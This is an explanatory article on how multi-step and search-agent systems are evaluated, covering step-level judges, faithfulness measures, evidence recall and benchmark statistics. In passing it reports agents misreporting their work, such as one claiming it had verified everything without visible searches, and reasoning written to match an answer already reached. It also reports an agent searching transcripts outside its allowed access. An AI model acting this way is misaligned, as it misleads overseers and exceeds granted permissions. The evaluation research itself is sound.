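The simpler test is equivalent to final-answer scoring, because it needs the reference answer and gives the decomposition the same mark as the final answer. Any valid strategy can pass, but so can an invalid one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on the presidents question. Adding the step that Madison was the third president and was born in Virginia might raise this to 0.95. The false step would then count as helpful under either version of the definition. A true step can also lower the probability, for example if "the Colony of Virginia" makes the model less likely to place the two birthplaces in the same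 state.

One of the paper's experiments shows that steps can help a model even when they don't contain sound reasoning. Human-written sub-questions and answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.0% to 88.6% on about 22,000 questions. When the researchers scrambled the words, accuracy was still 84.9%. They reasonably take the drop as evidence that the model used the meaning of the steps, but about three-fifths of the improvement remained when the steps were no longer readable.

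The definition also depends on the model. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require knowledge or reasoning, the same model's own sub-questions corrected 7.8% of its wrong answers but made 10.9% of its right answers wrong. Another model might have ignored the misleading sub-questions. This is not a problem for a developer choosing sub-questions for one model, but a benchmark that compares systems would give the same step different scores depending on the model.

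### Valid steps, wrong combination

In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested the first criterion separately from the final answer. They studied text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into an SQL database query, using 100 questions about a US government database of bridges. GPT-4.1 mini split 82 of these into 258 sub-questions. Two annotators marked a sub-question valid if it was a relevant and logically correct step towards answering the original question, whether or not its SQL worked.

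The annotators found 250 of the 258 sub-questions valid (96.9%), and 76 of the 82 questions had only valid sub-questions (92.7%). The two annotators agreed on 248 labels, and a third person settled the other ten. Only eight sub-questions were finally labeled invalid, fewer than the number of disagreements. The high agreement therefore comes mostly from steps that were obviously valid, and is weaker evidence that people can reliably recognize an invalid one.

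Valid sub-questions did not lead to better answers. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 mini got 86 of the 100 questions right when it wrote the SQL directly and 85 when it decomposed by default. Decomposition corrected five wrong answers and made six right ones wrong. These figures appear to come from a different run than the one the annotators marked, because the model split 72 questions in one and 82 in the other, so they don't show how many wrong answers followed a fully valid plan.

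In one failure, the system had to find the 15 states with the most bridges and rank each one among all the states by average bridge age and by total deck area. It identified the right sub-tasks but selected the 15 states first and then ranked them only against each other, so a state whose bridges are the 20th oldest in the country might be ranked 6th. A grader who marks the sub-questions one at a time would find nothing wrong. Liao and colleagues warn that valid sub-questions can also be incomplete or in the wrong order, so a test of sufficiency has to cover how the system combines the answers.

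### Whether each step follows from the last

Sub-questions in an agent's run are often search queries, with written reasoning in between. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of "faithfulness" for such a run.

- Think-search: the query addresses a gap in knowledge that the agent's previous piece of reasoning raised.
- Information-think: the reasoning after a search makes valid use of the text that the search retrieved.
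- Think-answer: the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. For the third, a program checked whether the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. These are the results on HotpotQA for four search agents with 7 billion parameters, as percentages.

| Agent | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
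| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for correct format | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The agents are within three points of each other on final answers, but their information-think scores range from 16.0 to 58.6. Zhou and colleagues read the second agent's runs and found that it often issued its next query without writing anything about the document it had just retrieved.

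These measures don't require a particular strategy. An agent that follows decomposition B scores well if it writes that it will try Virginia, searches for presidents born there and reads the two names off the list. But the measures test whether the parts of a run are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. An agent can pass all three even if it relies on a page that gives the wrong birthplace. The Madison run would fail the information-think check only if a retrieved page made clear that he was the fourth president.

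### Finding the harmful step

An agent's run also contains harmless dead ends, so Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, count a step as an error only if it affects the path to the answer. They gave 465 tasks to three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks, which produced 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into segments, each with a single local aim, such as checking a source or comparing candidates.

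A segment is an error if the agent introduces, relies on or finalizes a mistaken or unsupported judgment that matters for the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects don't count. Two language models flagged possible errors, and human experts then accepted, rejected or revised them. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on the work.

Errors appeared in 97.3% of the failed trajectories, but also in 36.9% of the successful ones. Experts marked 2.9% of retrieval segments as errors, compared with 60.5% of segments in which an agent decided on a candidate or an answer. Counting only bad searches would therefore miss most of the errors, which occurred when agents committed to a conclusion.

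One successful run had to find the title of an essay on the Crimean War by a history student who later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A sub-agent reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched this description, but no searches supporting its report were visible, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report, wrote that it had verified everything, and gave the correct title.

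If the log contains no search, the sub-agent may have invented its findings, or the framework may simply not have recorded the search. Wang and colleagues removed trajectories with missing records when they selected 1,000 for their benchmark, TELBench, but the 36.9% comes from the full collection, so some of those errors may only be gaps in the logs.

### Combining the checks into one score

A benchmark usually needs a number for each system, so its designers have to decide how to combine the checks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a formula that keeps the final answer in charge:

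- Utility = E^*a* × C^*b* if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise
- C = βG + (1 − β)R

E is efficiency, C is "cognitive quality", and *a*, *b* and β are weights. G measures how well the evidence the agent cites supports the claims in its final answer. R measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information the researchers planted.

To calculate G, a program splits the answer into separate claims, estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports each one, and takes the geometric mean. An unsupported claim lowers G more than it would lower an ordinary average. If the probabilities for four claims are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, then G is (0.9³ × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.52, while the average is 0.70. But G covers only the claims in the final answer, so it would miss the Madison error if the agent answered just "yes, both in Virginia".

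Efficiency depends on whether each step brought a gain, meaning that its retrieved text resembles the correct final answer more closely than any earlier text did. The gain is the size of that improvement, or zero if there is none. To measure resemblance, a program converts each retrieved text and the correct answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Two steps in a row with no gain can lead to a penalty.

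This is a version of helpfulness and has similar problems. To answer the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, the agent must first find the place. The page that names the place may be less similar to the currency's name than an irrelevant page about money that the agent has already read, and then this necessary step gets no credit. If the correct answer is "yes", similarity to it means very little.

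On 500 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy of the open models, at 65.8%, but a utility of only 0.65. AgentFounder got 60.1% right and had a utility of 0.81. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy gives an illusion of quality. But AgentFounder's 0.81 can't be an average over all the tasks if efficiency stays below 1, because wrong answers score zero and would limit that average to about 0.60. The reported utilities presumably cover only correct answers. If so, multiplying them by accuracy gives averages over all tasks of about 0.49 for AgentFounder and 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.1. WebSailor-V2, with a published utility of 0.78, also comes out at about 0.49, so AgentFounder's lead over it disappears.

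*MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) scores the process separately from the result. It tests 13 systems on 100 tasks that call for a research report instead of a short answer. An LLM judge scores each system's process for breadth of search, depth of analysis, refinement of earlier conclusions, critical thinking and efficiency. The judge also compares the process with the report in both directions and checks how the system handled conflicting sources.

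The systems' reports included most of their findings, but also much that could not be traced to their research. On text-only tasks, the highest-scoring system, MiroThinker-H1, scored 87.0 out of 100 for including its findings in the report and 63.3 for how well the report's conclusions could be traced back to its research process. Doubao scored lowest on the second measure, at 36.8.

Process scores correlated at 0.88 with a combined score for report quality and accuracy. The team takes this as evidence that process scoring is valid. But the two scores aren't fully independent, because part of the process score comes from reading the report and related GPT models judged both. The criteria also reflect a particular view of good research. Searching widely makes sense for a market analysis but is unnecessary for the presidents question, which one page can answer.

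A third approach maps how the evidence was used. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each search as a point in a graph, with arrows to the later searches that used its results and to the final answer. If a fact in the answer has no source in the run, the model apparently supplied it from memory, and the graph shows this with an arrow from a point called "prior knowledge". A program extracts the searches and a language model draws most of the arrows. Compared with 100 graphs made by hand, the arrows had an F1 of 0.86.

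Sang and colleagues calculate three things from the graph: whether the evidence has the expected shape, whether the searches behind the answer cover the question's requirements, and how far the answer depends on unverified memory. They tested five agents on 270 questions, giving 1,350 runs. Among runs by the same agent, a correct run scored higher than an incorrect one 84.0% to 85.6% of the time on average, depending on the question set, compared with 50% by chance.

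The second measure works only if it counts just the main path to the answer, since an agent may search for a requirement and then ignore what it finds. On BrowseComp questions, coverage of the requirements separated correct from incorrect runs 76.4% of the time when only the main path counted. When any search in the run could count, the figure fell to 45.9%, no better than chance.

Using an expected shape again favors some strategies over others. If an agent can check a question's requirements separately, the score is the share of useful arrows that lead directly to the answer. If one requirement depends on another, the score is the share that lie on the longest path to the answer. Suppose a system follows decomposition A with four searches. Each man's identity leads to his birthplace, and the two birthplaces lead to the answer. Two of the four arrows go directly to the answer, and the longest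 path also has two arrows, so A scores 0.5 either way. B scores 1 because it needs one search and one arrow, even though both strategies are valid and well supported.

A tidy graph can also lead to the wrong answer. The researchers examined 100 runs whose process scores didn't match their results. Of these, 68 scored high but were wrong. In one of those, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic, then kept collecting facts about them even when some contradicted the question. Among the runs that scored low but were correct, one made several nearly identical searches and others relied on memory as a shortcut.

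### How reliable the judges are

Most of these methods use language models to judge whether a step is acceptable. Their errors add up over a run, just as errors in marking sub-answers do. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 30% of sound seven-step runs (1 − 0.95⁷). For 12 steps, the average number of segments in a TELBench trajectory, the share of sound runs flagged rises to 46%. To keep that share at 10% for seven-step runs, the judge could wrongly flag only about 1.5% of sound steps.

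Most of the flags could then be false. If ten of 100 seven-step runs with correct answers contained a real error, the judge would wrongly flag about 27 of the other 90. Even if it caught all ten runs with errors, 27 of the 37 flagged runs would be sound.

Assuming that the judge's errors are independent is probably too pessimistic, because a judge that misunderstands a question may flag several steps in the same run. If all its false flags fell in the same runs, only 5% of sound runs would be affected. An evaluator can also report the average share of steps that pass, and a 5% error rate lowers that average by only five points, however long the run is. But the average can understate the harm from a single error, since a seven-step run with one fatal mistake still scores 86%.

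Real judges often do worse than 95%. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by having one of their team label 100 examples of the information-think measure. The judge agreed with 85 of the labels, and a smaller model they had trained on the judge's decisions agreed with 91. These figures combine false flags with missed errors, and they rest on one person's opinion.

Locating an error is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues asked judges to list the faulty segments in the 1,000 TELBench trajectories, each of which contains at least one. They also tested DRIFT, a method that lists the agent's claims, checks the support for each and traces which later steps relied on it. The table shows how often each judge found the first error.

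| Judge | Reading the whole run once | With DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.9% |

Picking one of 12 segments at random would succeed about 8% of the time. Newer models may do better, but these results give little reason to trust a judge that reads a long log once and names the step where things went wrong.

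A correct final answer also seems to make judges lenient. Many judges that read the Crimean War run in one pass reported no errors. An evaluator could reduce this effect by hiding the final answer while the judge marks the earlier steps, but the judge would then find it harder to tell which steps mattered.

When the MiroMind team replaced the GPT judge in *MiroEval* with Gemini, overall scores on text-only tasks rose by 13 to 17 points, but the systems stayed in the same order. The lowest of the 13 systems originally scored 60.2, and only four scored above 70. If the increase applied to all of them, every system would pass a threshold of 70 with the new judge. The scores are therefore better for ranking systems than for deciding whether one is good enough. The ranking also calls for some caution, because the team's own system came first, 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI Deep Research. In a small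 check, five experts ranked ten systems on five of the tasks and put the same three at the top.

The order isn't always so stable. Zhou and colleagues also measured think-search faithfulness with a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another. On HotpotQA, the LLM judge gave one version of ReSearch 71.5% and the smallest DeSA agent 36.1%. The small model gave them 61.6% and 63.6%, reversing their order. A query can be a sensible response to a piece of reasoning without following from it logically, so the two models were partly measuring different things.

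Breaking the judgment into smaller decisions may help. Sang and colleagues compared their graph scores with GPT-5.2, which read each complete trajectory and predicted whether its final answer was correct. GPT-5.2 was right 73.8% of the time and the graph scores 77.6%. The difference was larger on successful runs, of which GPT-5.2 correctly identified 47.5% and the graph scores 75.0%.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

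A log records which searches an agent ran and which pages it received. The reasoning between these steps is the model's own account, and even a sound account may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, studied whether sub-questions make a model's stated reasoning a more reliable account of how it reached its answer. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single text. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. They then cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the altered part. Using separate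 contexts made the reasoning much more faithful by these tests, but lost some of the accuracy gained from step-by-step reasoning.

An evaluator could apply the same test to the presidents question. After the system has found both birth states, the evaluator changes Jefferson's from Virginia to Ohio and lets the system finish. A system that still answers "yes" wasn't using that sub-answer.

Zhou and colleagues, reviewing research up to 2025, still report that written steps don't necessarily reveal what caused a model's output. Their own faithfulness measures compare one part of a run with another but don't test whether altering a step changes the answer. A model could therefore reach an answer first, write reasoning to match it, and score well.

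A low score is also ambiguous. The version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded for format stated its final answer in its last piece of reasoning only 12.2% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary version, yet the two were equally accurate. The model must often have taken the answer from a retrieved page or from memory without writing it down first. An evaluator who treated every such answer as unsupported would probably be wrong about some of them.

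The evidence graphs have the same limit. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an influence that never appears in the log. If a model used a page without mentioning it in its reasoning, the graph may lack an arrow for that influence. The MiroMind team likewise leaves open whether the untraceable parts of the reports came from unwritten reasoning, invention or unlogged steps.

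Altering steps is a more direct test, but it requires many reruns. Testing every step of a seven-step run takes seven partial reruns, and each should be repeated because an agent may answer differently even if nothing has changed. The evaluator must also be able to edit the run partway through, which isn't possible with a commercial system that returns only a finished answer.

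## Required evidence as a test that allows different strategies

A benchmark can leave the sub-questions unmarked and check instead whether the system found the documents or facts that a sound answer needs. The system is then free to plan and search in any way that turns up the evidence. The usual measure is evidence recall. If *E* is the set of documents that annotators labelled for a question, and *R* is the set that the system retrieved at any point in its run, then:

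- Evidence recall = (number of documents in both *R* and *E*) / (number of documents in *E*)

Suppose annotators labelled the pages on Washington and Jefferson for the question about the birth states of the first and third presidents. They could also have labelled four facts: who was first, who was third, and where each was born.

| Run | Pages found | Recall of pages | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
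| Decomposition A | Washington, Jefferson | 2/2 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Decomposition B | List of presidents by birthplace | 0/2 = 0 | 4/4 = 1 |
| A, with Madison by mistake | Washington, Madison | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Both versions catch the Madison mistake, which final-answer scoring misses. But page labels give decomposition B no credit, because it used a page that nobody labelled. Fact labels treat A and B alike, but they are harder to score, because a judge, often an LLM, has to decide whether a page states a fact, whereas a program can match document IDs. Neither version measures how the system used its evidence. If Jefferson's page had been among the Madison run's search results, the run would have scored 1 without using it.

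### From HotpotQA to BrowseComp-Plus

HotpotQA made this kind of label common in 2018. Its questions come with "supporting facts", the sentences that support the answer, so an evaluator can score the sentences a system selects as well as its answer. The system usually receives the paragraphs containing these sentences, mixed with others, so this tests selection more than search.

BrowseComp tests how well agents search the live web, but it stores only questions and answers. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents and labelled the relevant ones. They began by giving OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asking for a list of clues, each with a supporting web page and the text that supports it. Of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, they dropped 124 because o3 gave no usable evidence and 137 because a page wouldn't download.

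Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the rest. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether the clues together settled the whole question. If not, they searched for more evidence for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed. On average, a question has 6.1 "evidence documents", which support its clues, and 2.9 of these are "gold documents", which contain the final answer, sometimes only implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many publications an author has, the author's own list of them is a gold document even if it doesn't state the number.

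The researchers made the search harder by having GPT-4o split every question into about seven sub-queries and adding the pages that Google returned for them. The full collection has 100,195 documents. The sub-queries served only to gather distractors, and the benchmark doesn't compare an agent's sub-questions with them.

With the collection fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search tool and hold everything else constant. BM25 matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares meanings.

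| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Evidence recall, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Evidence recall, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 36.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 3.1% | 10.4% | 7.8% |

Three of these models more than doubled their accuracy with a better search tool, so a BrowseComp score reflects both the model and its search engine. Recall can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. With the Qwen3 tool, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were less than a point apart on accuracy, but Opus 4 found far more of the evidence.

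The labelled documents are nearly always enough to answer the question. GPT-4.1 got 93.5% right when it received all of them and didn't have to search, and annotators confirmed that the documents also answered the remaining questions. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.4% when it had to search to 83.3% when it received the documents. It had averaged fewer than one search per question, so its main weakness was searching rather than reading.

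However, a set of evidence can be enough to prove an answer without every piece being necessary. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was higher than its recall, which is possible because an agent can identify a person from three clues without checking the other two. Full recall is a reasonable standard for a proven answer, but a system can reason well without meeting it.

### Failures to find and failures to use

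Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared six agents that had the same search tool and used these labels to sort the agents' errors. A wrong answer is a "retrieval gap" if no gold document ever appeared in the run and a "utilization gap" if at least one did. A program can apply this rule without a judge once it knows which final answers are wrong.

| Agent | Accuracy | Recall of gold documents | Median searches |
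|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

Agents with higher recall were generally more accurate, but the agent that searched most did worst. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for every agent except Kimi, for which utilization gaps made up a small majority. In most retrieval gaps, the agent had found no evidence documents, so it was searching in the wrong area rather than missing only the last page.

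Six agents are too few to establish a firm correlation, and a more capable model might be better at both searching and answering. Liu and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

The utilization gap is harder to interpret than the retrieval gap. Liu and colleagues describe gold documents as sufficient to derive the answer, but the annotators checked only whether a document contained the answer. For example, a list of an author's seven publications can contain the answer without showing that the question is about that author. An agent that retrieved the list but none of the pages identifying the author would count as failing to use its evidence, even though it had little reason to choose that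 list.

Liu and Zhu's check partly answers this objection. GPT-4o got 87.4% right when it received only the gold documents and 87.5% when it received all the evidence, so the extra pages hardly mattered. But GPT-4o received only a few pages, all relevant, while Kimi's searches returned an average of 60.5 different documents per question, and Kimi had to determine which were reliable.

An agent may also retrieve a document without seeing the answer in it. Search results show only the first 512 tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of the questions, the answer doesn't appear that early in any gold document. An agent that doesn't open the page in such a case has made a navigation error rather than a reasoning error.

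Unfinished runs also affect the split. Kimi gave no answer on 16.5% of the questions, and leaving those runs out lowers retrieval gaps from 48.0% of its errors to 24.4%, which makes its problem look much more like one of reading. Liu and colleagues attribute another 19.9% of Kimi's wrong answers to formatting because they closely resembled the reference text, so some may not be real errors. But a near match can also be a different name, so 19.9% is probably an upper limit.

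### One accuracy score split into four

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates finding evidence from using it on a different kind of task. An agent starts from one computer-science paper and follows citations to one or two gold papers that contain the answer to a multiple-choice question, without being told which papers these are. The 1,011 questions have four options each. Each run is limited to 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points of tool use. Reading a section uses five points, so an agent can read at most six.

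Alongside accuracy, the benchmark reports four things:

- Retrieval: the share of questions on which the agent read at least one section of every gold paper.
- Synthesis: the share of those questions that it answered correctly, called the conversion rate.
- Tool use: the average number of tool calls per turn, which describes a style and has no better or worse direction.
- Resource use: the tokens, turns and points spent, and how often a run hit one of the limits before answering.

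Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished within a point of each other on accuracy.

| | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 76.6% |
| Retrieval, one gold paper | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Retrieval, two gold papers | 77.7% | 60.0% |
| Conversion, one gold paper | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Conversion, two gold papers | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| Tool calls per turn | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Average tokens per question | 110,500 | 95,800 |
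| Runs that hit the token limit | 6.7% | 3.5% |

Opus found the papers more often, but Sonnet more often answered correctly once it had them. The first difference is well supported because both models ran on the same questions. The second is less certain because each conversion rate covers only the questions on which that model found the papers, and Sonnet's questions may have been easier. Park and colleagues rank models on conversion only when a test on shared questions finds a difference, as it does in favor of Gemini 3 Pro over Sonnet on questions with two gold papers. The two Claude models also ran with different reasoning settings.

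The split can show a decline that accuracy alone does not. Between Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 38.1%, but the share of two-paper questions on which the model read both papers fell from 47.2% to 30.2%. Gemini 3 Flash ran out of tokens on 27.7% of questions, and a final-answer score would not distinguish those runs from wrong answers.

Reading "at least one section" is a lenient test, since the section may be irrelevant to the question. Park and colleagues also report a stricter version that requires the agent to read a section that directly states the evidence. On two-paper questions, the stricter version lowers Opus from 77.7% to 63.9% and Sonnet from 60.0% to 47.9%.

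### Labels for each hop, and rules about where to look

Park and colleagues contrast their approach with AgenticRAGTracer, the benchmark that You and colleagues built hop by hop. Its labels show the hop at which a run went wrong, but not whether the system failed to retrieve or failed to reason. Knowing the hop is useful when failures are common, and on the hardest questions GPT-5 gave the exact answer only 22.6% of the time. A system can satisfy a hop's label with any sequence of searches that establishes the right fact, but a strategy that bypassed the hop would look like a failure.

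Some questions have no document to label. If a company never wrote a review after an incident, for example, an agent can justify saying so only by looking where the review would have been. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) handles such cases by giving each question a "contract" that lists the places an agent must check, the evidence it may not use, and the date after which documents don't count. The contract doesn't prescribe an order or a path. A program then compares it with the agent's recorded searches.

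For questions about something that didn't happen, Flynt bases 70% of the score on the search record and 30% on the answer. It multiplies the combined score by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the rate at which the agent broke the access and date rules, so a rate of 25% leaves 56% of the score. One question asked whether a human resources employee could have known about a design discussion. The agent searched meeting transcripts that the employee's role didn't allow them to open.

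GroundEval's main example is weaker support for checking evidence than it first appears. DeepSeek V4 Pro denied that a page existed without having opened it, and two LLM judges with no reference answer rated the response 0.90 and 0.85. The page did exist, so ordinary final-answer scoring would have marked the response wrong. The final answers in the other two worked examples were also wrong. A control test provides a better argument. Without tools, the model could check nothing, yet it scored 0.487 on the questions about absence, about what guessing would achieve.

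A program drafts the contract from an agent's runs, and a human reviewer corrects the draft. If the draft omits a place where the answer could be found and the reviewer doesn't add it, an agent that looks there gets no credit.

### Whether the required evidence is unique

All these measures assume that the labelled evidence is what a sound answer needs. Geva and colleagues tested how far people agree on evidence when they built StrategyQA. Three workers searched Wikipedia separately for paragraphs that answered the same step of the same decomposition. The researchers compared their choices with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items in both together:

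- J(P₁, P₂) = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁ ∪ P₂|

If one worker chooses paragraphs 1 and 2 and another chooses 2 and 3, they share one of the three paragraphs chosen, so J = 0.33. The average J was 0.43 for paragraphs and 0.69 for the pages they came from.

Most of this disagreement doesn't seem to be error, since several paragraphs often state the same fact. When other workers checked the paragraphs for 217 steps, the majority accepted them as evidence in 93% of cases. But some workers did miss evidence, since one worker's paragraphs were sufficient for only 79 of 100 whole questions.

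The effect on recall could be large. Suppose each worker picks one paragraph per step, and two workers pick the same one 43% of the time. If a question has two such steps and they are independent, a system that chose evidence exactly the way a second worker does would match both of the first worker's paragraphs only 18% of the time (0.43²). Matching pages instead of paragraphs would raise this to 48%. These workers all followed the same strategy, and a different strategy would lower the match further.

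A benchmark can reduce the problem by grouping interchangeable documents. It would count a fact as found if the system retrieved any document in its group, and recall would be the share of groups covered. StrategyQA's three sets of choices would provide a starting point for these groups. For the presidents question, the list by birthplace would belong to both men's groups.

BrowseComp-Plus seems to suffer less from this problem, at least for its gold documents. Agents that retrieved no gold document were right only 2.2% of the time, which suggests that unlabelled pages rarely supplied the answer. Its questions are about obscure facts, and the collection is closed. On the open web the labels would be less complete. When Chen and colleagues added 9.7 million documents to the collection, the share of evidence documents among the Qwen3 tool's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. They acknowledge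 that some of the new documents may be useful, even though the measure treats them all as irrelevant. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so the new documents probably distracted it more than they helped.

### Facts from memory and documents left unused

A system may also know a fact without retrieving it. The experts who answered StrategyQA questions already knew some of the facts, so they averaged only 1.25 searches per question, although a question has about 2.3 evidence paragraphs. In AgentHop, the six leading commercial models answered 49% to 73% of the questions correctly without tools, compared with 25% for guessing.

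AgentHop's published figures let us calculate how often agents answered correctly without reading every gold paper. Sonnet left at least one gold paper unread on 292 questions and still answered about 113 of them (39%) correctly. Opus did the same on about 57 of 171 (33%). Some of these answers must have been guesses. Others could have come from memory, from one gold paper out of two, or from an abstract, which the agent can see without being counted as having read the paper.

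So a missing document is evidence of failure only if the system couldn't have gotten the fact anywhere else. That condition nearly holds on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents without a gold document almost never succeeded, but it clearly doesn't hold on AgentHop. A benchmark's designers can check it by running the models without tools and counting the questions they still get right. Where the condition doesn't hold, an evaluator can report that the system didn't retrieve the document, but can't conclude that its answer was a guess.

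Retrieving a document shows only that the system had the opportunity to use it. Citations are slightly better evidence of use. With the Qwen3 tool, GPT-5 retrieved 79.0% of the evidence documents in BrowseComp-Plus and cited 62.3% of them in its answers. But a model can cite a document it didn't rely on, or rely on one without citing it.

A gap in the evidence also doesn't prove what caused a wrong answer, because a system that missed one document may have made its mistake with another. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) argues that inspecting a run can't establish whether a suspicious hop caused the final answer, and that the standard labels in HotpotQA and MuSiQue don't identify the responsible hop either. Its benchmark plants a fault at a chosen hop before the run begins, so the evaluator knows where the problem started and can observe what follows.

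## What each scoring choice lets a benchmark conclude

Final-answer accuracy directly supports only the claim that a system correctly answers questions like those in the benchmark. Someone choosing a system may also want to know whether it plans well or whether anyone could check its work, and that requires other evidence.

| Claim about a system | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that doesn't |
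|---|---|---|
| It answers such questions correctly | Final-answer accuracy over enough questions | Step scores alone, since sound steps can end in a wrong answer |
| It plans well | Checks that its sub-questions are sound, answerable and together sufficient; final answers with its own plan compared with final answers under a good supplied plan | Final-answer accuracy alone; low similarity to one reference |
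| It fails at search and not at combining facts | Final answers with and without the evidence supplied; evidence recall alongside accuracy | A single final-answer score |
| Someone can audit its answers | Checks that the retrieved evidence supports each claim in the run | Final-answer accuracy; answers to sub-questions that the evaluator posed separately |
| It will hold up on new questions | Final answers on new questions, on altered facts and over repeated runs | Accuracy on one set of published questions |

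A claim about planning requires a comparison in which only the plan changes. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues) makes such a comparison by replacing a model's own sub-questions with the reference ones, and this requires scoring only the final answers.

The all-at-once answers from *OrchestraBench* were all correct, but they give an auditor little to check. Separately posed sub-questions, like those of Tang, Ng and Tung, don't help the auditor either, because they weren't part of the run that produced the answer.

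### Two systems that swap places

Suppose system A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 54 of them with sound steps, and system B answers 62 correctly, 45 with sound steps. System B leads by two points if only final answers are scored, but system A leads by nine if the steps must also be sound.

The standard error of a score estimates how much the score would typically vary if the benchmark had drawn a different 100 questions of the same kind. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

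- System A's accuracy: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 4.9 points
- System B's accuracy: √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 4.9 points
- The difference between them, if the two scores are independent: √(4.9² + 4.9²) = 6.9 points

The two-point gap is less than a third of its standard error, so it is almost no evidence of which system is more accurate. The benchmark would need nearly 5,000 questions for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error. The standard error is smaller when both systems answer the same questions and tend to succeed on the same ones, but it is rarely small enough to make a two-point gap on 100 questions good evidence.

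The nine-point gap has a standard error of 7.0 points, so system A's lead on sound answers could also be chance. The best-supported difference is in the share of correct answers with an unsound step, which is 6 of 60 (10%) for system A and 17 of 62 (27%) for system B. That 17-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error.

System A is probably the better choice for someone who has to defend each answer, but someone who only needs answers has no good reason here to prefer either system. On new questions where the same shortcuts still work, system B will probably score about 62 again. If the new questions block those shortcuts, for example by altering the facts, system B could fall towards 45 and system A towards 54.

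All of this assumes that the step marks are right, and judges make enough mistakes for that to matter. If nine of the 17 system B runs marked unsound were valid but unusual, the two systems would tie at 54. Only 23 runs are in question across both systems, so a person could check them all.

### MoNaCo's 90,000 intermediate answers

A benchmark can include a lot of information about steps and still score only final answers. For MoNaCo, Wolfson and colleagues asked 24 workers to write questions that would interest a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. One of the 1,315 questions is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. Answering it takes 16 steps and evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages.

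Four experienced workers decomposed the questions, using the notation from BREAK. A program then turned each step into questions for other workers to answer. If one step returned a list of French kings, the next step became a separate question about each king. The program also did the counting, sorting and arithmetic. The decompositions produced 90,773 intermediate questions, with a median of 23 per complex question. Workers earned $0.50 for answering a question with a list and $0.20 for any other, so one answer to every intermediate question would cost about $20,700 before checking.

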